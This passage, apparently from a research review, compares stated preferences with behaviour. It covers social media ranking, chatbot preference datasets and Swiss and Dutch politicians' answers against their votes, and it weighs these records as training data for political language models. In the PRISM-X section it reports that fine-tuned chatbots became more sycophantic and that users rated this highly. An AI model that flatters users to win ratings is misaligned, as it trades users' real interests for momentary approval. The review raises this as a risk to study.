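*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) gave eight open models political personas. The personas moved the models' positions on the Political Compass Test, a quiz with an economic and a social axis, but shifted their judgments of hate speech by at most 0.13 standard deviations. This is consistent with personas changing what models say more than what they do. But recognising hate speech isn't a party-political choice, so even a good persona might not change it much.

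*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) covers about 3,000 runs of the same quiz on models fine-tuned with eight datasets, some political and some not. Fine-tuning changed the scores significantly, but whether the training text was political made no significant difference. If a model's positions shift after training on party answers, a developer therefore can't assume that the content of the answers caused the shift.

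A suitable experiment would train one model on a party's comments and a control model on unrelated text. Before and after training, researchers would ask both models for their positions on issues such as the minimum wage and have them choose between draft bills on the same issues, with and without a neutral option. If the party model's agreement with its party rose from 55% to 85% in its statements but only to 60% in its choices, while the control model stayed at 55% on both, the training would have changed mainly what the model says.

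## Ordinary users' stated preferences compared with their behaviour

Research on ordinary users of social media and chatbots gives reasons to doubt that behaviour should be the standard for checking statements, whether the comparison is between people's answers and their votes or between a model's statements and its choices. Companies record what these users do in great detail, and when researchers ask the same people whether they wanted what they got, they often say they didn't.

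### An audit of Twitter's ranking algorithm

Most social media companies rank posts by predicted engagement, such as likes, replies, reposts and viewing time. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) examines whether users want the posts this ranking selects. It reports a study of 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed.

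Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, described their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged whether it was hostile to the other political side.

The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations of the chronological feeds' scores across users.

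| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 | not reported separately |
| Readers want to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.75 means that the political tweets in an average ranked feed were angrier than those in about 77% of chronological feeds. The ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. The hostility figure is harder to interpret because tweets that readers considered non-political counted as zero, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues explain in their 2023 preprint. A feed with more political tweets would therefore score higher even if each political tweet was no more hostile.

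Users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall but liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. Yet in Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A company that looked only at time spent would conclude that its users were happy with the political content.

The audit compared participants' survey answers with the output of an algorithm meant to predict engagement. It did not record what participants clicked on, so bad predictions could account for some of the gap.

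### The cost of ranking by stated preferences

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. This feed was less partisan and hostile than the engagement feed, and it contained less anger, sadness and anxiety.

The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents were about as common as before. Compared with the engagement feed, it didn't significantly change how readers felt about either side. An AI system that closely followed such preferences might be pleasant to use but fail at Overton pluralism, because it would leave out reasonable views that the user would rather not see.

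A small change to how tied tweets are ranked seems to help. Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed contained much less hostility towards opponents and didn't show readers more of their own side.

These results come from a small pool of tweets. The two original feeds shared 2.35 tweets on average, which left about 18 distinct tweets, so the third feed had to include more than half of them. A platform choosing from thousands of posts could produce much larger effects, good or bad. For instance, it might find civil posts by political opponents that users would welcome.

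### Likes, reposts and replies

Some kinds of engagement match people's stated values better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users in 2024 how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the values in different sets of posts.

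Posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from among these had a correlation of −0.15. The likely reason appears in the users' own engagement:

| Compared with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
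| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People often reply to a post because they object to it. According to code that Twitter published in 2023, its algorithm could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Someone who argues with posts they dislike may therefore be shown more of them. This person's behaviour is consistent with their values, but the algorithm wrongly counts their replies as approval.

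The evidence for this explanation is thin. The researchers recorded 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, and only 6.8% of these, about 65, were replies. Epstein and colleagues call for an experiment to test the mechanism. A replication did confirm that the algorithm promoted posts at odds with Democrats' values, while for Republicans the correlation was slightly positive.

### A model of inconsistent preferences

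Even correctly interpreted behaviour can mislead when people do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, although the guest would have preferred to have it taken away. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the host can't tell the two cases apart by how fast the bowls empty.

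In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and views one item after another. While the reflective self is interested, each item is worth *v* to it. Each item also costs *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, the reflective self stays interested with probability *q*. Once it has lost interest, the impulsive self makes the user view another item with probability *p* each time. On average,

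items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

wellbeing = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those viewed after the user would have liked to stop. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, so the user wants five items on average and gains 1 from each:

| Pull on the impulsive self (*p*) | Items viewed | Wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
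| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes harder to resist, the user views more and benefits less. In the last row, the reflective self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user quits. A platform that maximises viewing will make its content as hard to resist as it can without making the user quit, and at that level the user gains nothing.

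If the platform instead offers better content, which raises *q* to 0.875 and leaves *p* at 0, the user again views eight items, but wellbeing is 8 rather than 2. The platform records the same session length in both cases, so it needs other information, such as survey answers, to tell them apart.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones, but they can't prove this with their model. People may also say in surveys that they want serious news because it sounds respectable. Still, some evidence favours stated preferences. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, experts from seven large platforms agreed that ranking partly by survey answers can make users more likely to return. Returning is also behaviour, so what people do over months may support their stated preferences even when their clicks do not.

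### What people want from a chatbot

The best-known dataset that records both chatbot users' stated preferences and their behaviour is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024). Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, first said how important it was that a language model be factual, safe, creative and so on. They then held about six conversations each, some about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Afterwards, participants judged the best answer on the qualities from the survey and said how much each quality had influenced their choice.

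The survey answers correlated only weakly with these later judgments. Kirk and colleagues suggest several reasons. People may find it hard to describe their preferences in general terms, or may say what they think the researchers want to hear. Someone who cares about safety may also never raise a subject where it matters, or may find none of the four answers safe. But both the survey answers and the later judgments are self-reports, so comparing them doesn't test whether people's priorities match the ratings they gave.

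Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, ran that test on 29,347 of the rated answers. Length, which the survey hadn't mentioned, was the feature most strongly linked to high ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100, even though the models were told to keep their answers to about 50 words. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings about two points lower, and warnings made almost no difference.

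Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured each quality. When they used features of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, people who cared more about a quality didn't reward it noticeably more. When they used other participants' opinions of each model, priorities and ratings did match. For example, people who gave creativity a high priority tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. Some of the apparent gap between priorities and ratings is therefore a measurement problem, much like the loosely matched motions in the Dutch study of party answers.

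Specific statements were more informative than general ones. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ones, while their general priorities did little to predict this. General wishes also differed in content from reasons for particular choices in *Beyond Preferences*, a 2026 study of the principles people want models to follow. The study found words about tone in 25.5% of PRISM participants' descriptions of good AI behaviour, but in only 3.6% of the reasons that annotators of another dataset gave for their choices. Different people wrote the two sets of texts, which may explain part of the difference.

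Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two answers a person would rate higher. A statistical model with no information about the individual was right 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's stated priorities, or the feature preferences inferred from their other ratings, did not detectably improve accuracy. Written feedback, the most useful personal information, added 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model added 1.11. With only about six conversations per person, past behaviour predicted someone's next choice no better than their stated priorities did.

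People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the main reason for wanting AI help with writing, but urgency had almost no relationship with their choices. The effort a text required was the strongest predictor. The paper calls this an inversion, which is too strong, because participants gave urgency and effort nearly equal average ranks (2.06 and 2.18).

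### Newer datasets

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-recruited 530 PRISM participants two years after the original study. The share who used language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%, but their stated preferences had changed little. 92% agreed that the instructions they had written for an AI in 2023 still reflected their preferences when they were shown them again.

Participants talked to four models at once without knowing which was which. Here is how often they preferred each model's first answer:

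| Model | Chosen first |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on PRISM ratings and adapted to the individual | 31.8% |
| Fine-tuned on all participants' ratings together | 28.5% |
| Not fine-tuned on PRISM | 22.0% |
| Given a description of the user in the prompt | 17.7% |

Training on ratings worked, but adapting to the individual added little. The poor result in the last row is only weak evidence against using stated preferences. Half of the descriptions contained only demographic facts, the others mixed statements with past ratings, and these models lost mostly because their answers were shorter.

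The fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rated both traits more highly, even after the researchers controlled for length. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026), 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot after trying a neutral one and a challenging one. They were more likely than the others to say the chatbot they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. Ratings carry some of the same risk as clicks, because a model can get high ratings by being agreeable in the moment.

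PRISM-X also recorded which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote. The favourite implied by these signals matched the one in people's explicit judgments in only 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% for picking one of four models at random. Explicit judgments were not perfectly consistent either, as participants ranked their highest-rated model first 69% of the time.

Other new datasets contain only part of this evidence. The one from Zhang and colleagues, the largest open preference dataset when it appeared in 2025, includes people's written explanations of their choices. *PLURAL* (2026) relies on statements alone. It uses a language model to turn each person's answers to a values survey into imagined questions for an AI, each with an answer the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. The PRISM results suggest that these guesses should be checked against real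 ratings before a model is trained on them.

### Intentions and actions

Psychologists have studied the same gap in everyday life for much longer. *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, a meta-analysis, combined 109 results from 47,548 people and found a correlation of 0.41 between intending to exercise and doing so. Intentions therefore accounted for about 17% of the variance in behaviour (0.41²).

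Swiss politicians' answers predicted their votes considerably better than people's intentions predicted their exercise. The counts of answers and votes that Fivaz and colleagues published correspond to a correlation of about 0.73, which means the answers account for about 53% of the variation in votes. The comparison is rough, because exercise takes repeated effort while a member of parliament only has to press a button. Time also seems to matter more for ordinary people. In *Meta-Analysis of the Reasoned Action Approach (RAA) to Understanding Health Behaviors*, intentions predicted behaviour better over shorter intervals, whereas how long ago a Swiss candidate had answered made no clear difference.

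A person who plans to exercise but stays on the sofa may still want to exercise and be too tired, busy or ill to do it. It would be a mistake to assume they prefer the sofa.

### How users differ from legislators

Users and legislators have different reasons for departing from what they say. Someone scrolling through a feed decides in moments, usually alone, and nobody asks them to justify a click. A member of parliament votes in public, often after a debate, and may face pressure from the party. Impulse is therefore a poor explanation for most broken campaign promises, and party discipline can't explain what users watch.

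How well an act matches a person's stated values probably depends more on whether it is meant as an endorsement, as a repost usually is and an angry reply is not, than on whether it is public. Swiss members of parliament voted in line with their earlier answers somewhat more often when parliament published the vote by name. But publicity alone isn't enough, since replies on X are also public and matched users' values less well than likes did.

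Clicks and legislators' votes also have different consequences. A click matters to someone building an AI system mainly as evidence of what the user wants, so little is lost by ignoring it if it is bad evidence. A legislator's vote helps decide the law even when the legislator dislikes the bill and is only following the party. The vote can therefore be a poor guide to the legislator's opinions but still accurately record how they used the power voters gave them.

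## Choosing between answers and votes as training data

Questionnaire answers and votes are imperfect evidence of what politicians think, but for different reasons. The choice between them as training data depends on what the model is for. A chatbot that explains a party's position needs different data from a program that forecasts votes or an assistant that acts on someone's behalf.

### What each record mixes with a politician's view

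A candidate's answer reflects both their views and how they want to appear in the campaign. Candidates may soften an answer to get more recommendations or follow their party's guidance, and Schwarz and colleagues suspect that candidates are tempted to answer tactically on some "hot potato" issues. Swiss candidates also compete with colleagues from their own party for personal votes. Fivaz and colleagues point out that this gives candidates a reason to stress their individual profiles, so their answers may exaggerate disagreement within parties. Answers also depend on the wording of the question, which usually describes a policy in general terms and leaves out the cost, the exceptions and the starting date.

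A legislator's vote reflects their own view together with the party line, duties to coalition partners and the exact text of the bill. Schwarz and colleagues quote Franz Müntefering, then Germany's vice-chancellor, complaining in 2006 that it was unfair to hold a coalition to what its parties had said in the campaign, a complaint the Dutch governing parties could also have made.

Parties without a binding coalition agreement also vote tactically. In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), Yuan, Salamanca and colleagues explain that the Swiss Greens sometimes moved towards the centre in their votes between 2015 and 2019 to strengthen their alliances there. A model trained on those votes would make the Greens look more moderate than their reputation suggests.

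Missing votes are even harder to interpret. Members of parliament can abstain for strategic reasons or miss a vote because they are ill, and the European Parliament doesn't record why a member didn't vote, as Kreutner and colleagues note.

### How votes hide disagreement within parties

In an illustrative example with inputs that resemble the Swiss results, candidates who win seats have given 1,000 answers on proposals they later vote on. Of these answers, 150 conflict with the party line, and in 100 of those cases the candidate later votes with the party. In 34 of the other 850 cases, the candidate later votes against the party.

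| | Vote with the party | Vote against the party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreed with the party line | 816 | 34 | 850 |
| Answer conflicted with the party line | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Total | 916 | 84 | 1,000 |

Answer and vote match in 816 + 50 = 866 cases, so congruence is 86.6%, close to the Swiss figure of 86.3%. Dissent from the party falls from 15% of answers to 8.4% of votes, a drop of more than two-fifths that the congruence figure doesn't show.

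The party line predicts 91.6% of the votes, more than the members' own answers do. Even when a member's answer conflicted with the party line, the member more often voted with the party. Someone who only wants to forecast votes could therefore ignore the answers and lose little accuracy.

Training on votes instead of answers would lose much of the disagreement within parties that pluralistic training is meant to keep. If dissent is spread evenly across the issues, two randomly chosen party colleagues disagree on 26% of questions (2 × 0.15 × 0.85) but on only 15% of votes (2 × 0.084 × 0.916). A model trained on the votes would therefore learn that parties are much more united than their candidates' answers suggest.

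The 15% may overstate the disagreement, though, if candidates exaggerate their differences to attract personal votes or if some members have since changed their minds.

Votes in the Swiss National Council contain little information beyond the member's party. Yuan and colleagues calculated a left–right score for each of 225 members from a random sample of 1,000 votes in the 2015–2019 term. They then had language models predict these scores on a scale from 0 (right) to 10 (left), using information such as the member's party, committees and speeches. The best set-up in their main comparison was off by 0.58 points on average, while giving every member their party's average score was off by only 0.30.

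That comparison is unfair to the language models. The party averages came from the same scores that the models had to predict, while the models saw at most three examples. The prompt also told them not to rely on the party label alone. A more useful result is how much of the variation lies between parties. The mean squared error is 7.44 if everyone gets the overall average and 0.20 if everyone gets their party's average, so party accounts for

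1 − 0.20/7.44 = 97%

of the variance in the voting scores. Only 3% is left for differences between members of the same party. (A single left–right score misses some disagreements, such as a dispute about animal testing that doesn't follow the usual divide, so the votes themselves contain somewhat more variety than this.)

### Most candidates never vote in parliament

A builder who replaces answers with votes also loses most of the people in the data, because most of those who write comments for smartvote never cast a vote in parliament. The Federal Statistical Office's *Another record number of candidatures* (2023) counted 5,909 candidates in the Swiss cantons that use proportional representation. The National Council has 200 seats, so at most 3.4% of these candidates could win one.

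Almost everyone who votes in parliament has also answered the questionnaire. Of the 200 members elected in 2023, 194 had completed it, according to Barmettler (2026) in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*.

The Federal Statistical Office reports that almost 30% of the candidates were under 30, and many of them stood on lists for a particular age group. A model trained only on votes would learn very little about how these younger candidates differ from older colleagues in the same party. When parties fill in the questionnaire, whole parties can be missing from the voting data. For example, most of the 64 parties in the Wahl-O-Mat data have never had a seat in the Bundestag.

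Whether to include the losing candidates depends on what the data is for. They are a distraction in a vote forecast, because their opinions don't directly affect what parliament decides. But leaving them out of a model of the opinions within a party would limit it to the views of candidates who won seats.

Votes cover many more subjects than questionnaire answers. Yuan and colleagues' sample alone contains 1,000 votes, while the 2023 questionnaire has 60 policy questions. But since members of the same party usually vote together, the additional votes mainly add information about parties rather than individuals.

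### Five ways to use the records

| Option | Best suited to | Tried before? |
|---|---|---|
| Train on answers only | Explaining a view | Yes, including in a chatbot that speaks for parties |
| Train on votes only | Forecasting a vote | Yes, in vote-prediction models, but apparently not in a chatbot that speaks for parties |
| Train on both and label the source | Explaining and forecasting with one model | Partly. Researchers have combined votes with tweets. Labelled answers and votes in a chatbot are a new proposal |
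| Weight answers by preference strength | Acting for someone | Apparently not. This is a new proposal |
| Train on answers and test on votes | Checking what a model has learned | Partly. Researchers have tested prompted and fine-tuned models on votes. Separate scores for dissenting votes are a new proposal |

#### Answers only

Someone who asks what the Greens think about a free trade agreement usually wants reasons as well as a position. Unlike recorded votes, candidates' comments provide reasons.

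Stammbach and colleagues, who trained their Swiss model on such comments, also tried naming a side, for or against, in the request instead of a party. From a quick look at the results, they judged the replies more varied than an untrained model's. Nobody appears to have named both a party and a side in the same request. With both, a user could ask for the case against a trade agreement as a Green opponent would make it, and the case for it as a Green supporter would. This would preserve some of the disagreement within a party that a party label alone tends to hide.

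The most serious objection to training on answers is that parties and candidates write them to win votes. A chatbot trained on these answers would repeat campaign material while sounding like a neutral adviser, and a voter might take what it says as a forecast of what the party will do. In the Dutch case, that forecast would have been wrong about half the time for the parties that entered government.

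Voters still have good reason to want to know what a party has told them, provided they can see that the chatbot is reporting those statements. It can begin with "In their answers before the 2023 election, most Green candidates…" instead of "The Greens will…". Stammbach and colleagues argue that a provider whose model has a particular leaning should be fully transparent about it, and the same standard could apply to the source of the model's positions. Labelling the source doesn't help a user who asks how the party will vote next month, because answers alone are the wrong data for that question.

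#### Votes only

A model meant to forecast votes must predict the effects of the party line and coalition duties too. Political scientists have trained models on votes for decades, and any new model has a strong baseline to beat, since party membership alone predicts most votes in both Switzerland and the United States.

A model trained on votes can learn a party's role in parliament as if it were the party's policy. It would learn from the Dutch Christian Democrats' votes that they oppose both more nuclear power and a moratorium on new plants. This pattern might predict their votes well while they govern, but fail once they go into opposition.

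A builder can reduce this problem by recording in each example who governed, who proposed the motion and whether the coalition agreement covered the subject. The model could then learn that governing parties reject opposition motions and apply the rule to whichever parties are in office. The data must include at least one change of government, because otherwise the same parties are always in office and the model can't distinguish the effect of governing from the effect of being a particular party.

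This reply justifies using votes to forecast what parties will do, but not to explain why they do it. Even with perfect information about the circumstances, the model would learn only that a party voted no, not its reasons.

#### Both records, with the source labelled

Researchers combined votes with public statements before chatbots became common. In *Align Voting Behavior with Public Statements for Legislator Representation Learning*, Mou, Wei and colleagues (2021) tried to solve two problems with voting records: they don't show motives, and they don't exist for newly elected members. The team collected votes in the US Congress since 2009 and the tweets of 735 legislators. They linked legislators, bills and hashtags in a network, so that members who had sponsored the same bills or used the same hashtags were close together. They then trained one model jointly to predict votes and the hashtags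 each legislator would use.

Mou and colleagues tested their system on the Congress after the one it had learned from. When trained on the vote task alone, it correctly predicted 89.8% of votes, including those of newcomers, compared with 85.8% for the best earlier method and 77.4% for always guessing "yes". They report that the full model, trained on both tasks, significantly improved on earlier methods. Much of the gain clearly came from how they represented legislators and bills, not from the hashtag task. Tweets are also a weaker source than questionnaires, because legislators choose which subjects to tweet about.

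A chatbot's builder could name the source in each training request. One example would ask for a Liberal's answer to the 2023 questionnaire, and another for a Liberal's vote on a named bill in 2025. After training, the operator or user would choose which to ask for. Ideally, the model could also explain where answers and votes differ, for example that a party promised a tax cut but voted against a bill to introduce one.

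The worked example shows why combining answers and votes could also give better forecasts than either record alone. A program that uses only the party line should assign every vote an 8.4% chance of dissent. One that also uses the member's answer can assign 33% when the answer conflicted with the party line and 4% when it agreed. The average squared difference between forecast and outcome (the Brier score, where lower is better) falls from 0.077 to 0.066. Both programs would still predict a party-line vote every time, but the second identifies the votes where dissent is more likely.

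Nearly all the answers would come from people who never sat in parliament, and all the votes from people who did, so a model trained on both could mistake differences between winners and losers for effects of holding office. In 2007, for example, the elected members stood somewhat to the right of the candidates as a whole. If the model were asked how a losing candidate would have voted, it might replace the candidate's views with those of the party's elected members.

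Members who appear in both records could help avoid this problem, because their answers and votes on the same proposal can be paired so that only the source differs. A builder could train on these pairs, or at least use them to check that switching the label changes the model's position where the member's position changed and nowhere else. But Fivaz and colleagues found only 4,800 pairs in votes from two parliamentary terms, and nobody knows whether a few thousand would be enough.

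#### Weighting by preference strength

An assistant that sorts amendments for a member of parliament, or suggests how a citizen should vote in a referendum, needs to know how firmly the person holds each view. Smartvote's four answer options show this, but builders often merge them into two.

The Swiss results suggest how much less a weak answer should count. If an answer matches the later vote with probability *m*, a standard measure of its value as evidence is

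w = ln(m / (1 − m)).

Full answers matched 92% of the time, so their weight is 2.4, while weak answers matched 66% of the time, so theirs is 0.7. Answers that matched half the time would get a weight of zero. During fine-tuning, the builder would multiply each example's contribution to the loss by its weight. The formula treats the answers as independent evidence, but they aren't independent when a candidate has copied several from the party, so the weights are only a starting point.

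Weighting has a drawback for pluralism: it reduces the influence of people with mixed feelings, who are not spread evenly across the parties. Schwarz and colleagues suspect that members of the centre parties hold weaker preferences on more issues. If so, weighting would underrepresent the centre and make politics look more polarised than it is.

A builder can answer this objection by keeping weak answers at full weight in a model that explains views, and teaching the model to express the doubt. "I lean towards the proposal, but the cost worries me" is a real position. An assistant can use a weak answer as a signal to ask the person before acting.

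In the Swiss data, an assistant that always followed a member's answer would have departed from the member's actual vote in 651 of 4,738 cases (13.7%). If it had asked the member whenever the answer was weak, it would have interrupted them in 23% of cases, and the mismatches would have fallen to 279 (5.9%). This assumes that the member would have told the assistant how they were going to vote.

An assistant acting for a politician could also ask the member whenever one of their answers conflicts with the party line. In the worked example, it would ask 150 questions per 1,000 votes, and 34 mismatches would remain. The member would decide whether to keep a promise or follow the party. An assistant trained on the member's past votes would tend to follow the party without asking.

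Builders should check the weights before using them in other settings, because they come from Swiss politicians' votes between 2003 and 2009, and the Dutch study found no clear effect of preference strength for parties. For citizens, a builder would need to compare citizens' earlier answers with their later decisions.

#### Votes as a held-out test

The last option is to train a model on answers and hold back the votes to test how well it predicts them. Kreutner and colleagues tested prompted models in this way, without training them on party positions. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a closer test, in which researchers fine-tuned models on political positions and then had them vote on bills in the US Congress. Fine-tuning generally brought the models' simulated votes closer to those of real members, especially for centrist positions,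 but it also made neighbouring positions on the left harder to tell apart. A pluralistic model with this weakness might represent the main camps well but the differences within them badly.

The obvious objection to such a test is that it penalises a model for politicians' changes of position. In the worked example, a program that repeats every member's answer perfectly gets a lower overall score than one that knows nothing except the party line:

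| Program | All 1,000 votes | 916 votes with the party | 84 votes against the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats each member's answer | 86.6% | 89.1% | 59.5% |
| Always follows the party line | 91.6% | 100% | 0% |

A builder who chose between the two programs by overall score would pick the one that predicts no disagreement within the parties. Scoring votes with and against the party separately shows this, because the program that repeats members' answers identifies 50 of the 84 dissenting votes and the other identifies none. It also helps to score agreement with the answers themselves, since a model can reproduce what members said accurately and still predict their votes poorly.

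Barmettler's experiment shows why it is worth testing models on concrete proposals. He gave 66 models the 2023 smartvote questionnaire and nine leading ones summaries of 48 Swiss referendums held between 2021 and 2026. He didn't name a party in the prompts, so the results show the models' own leanings. The models agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire, but most of the eight that answered on the referendums were closest to the centre. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict whether it sided with the left or the right in the referendums, though eight models are too few to exclude a moderate relationship. The answer scales and subjects also differed between the two tests, so the change doesn't prove that any model abandoned a position.

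Two of his results also show what can go wrong with such a test. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at almost the same rate. A model like this would appear to represent a party well if the party opposed most of the proposals in the test, so the test needs plenty of proposals that the party supports and plenty that it opposes. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of the electorate on 47 of the 48. It may share the centrist views that tend to win Swiss referendums, but it may also have learned the published results in training.

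Referendums could also supplement parliamentary votes in Switzerland. Parties publish an official recommendation on each proposal, and Barmettler used these recommendations for his comparison. A recommendation is still a statement, but it concerns an exact text and a decision about to take effect. It doesn't show disagreement within the party, so it can test only whether a model knows the party's official position.

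The number of usable votes is limited, because only about a quarter of the older Swiss questions closely matched a vote in parliament. Fivaz and colleagues suggest grouping answers by policy area, so that several answers together show, for example, that a candidate clearly favours environmental protection. A builder could then test a model on every environmental vote instead of only the few that match a question. This comparison is less exact, because a committed environmentalist can have good reasons to vote against a particular environmental bill.
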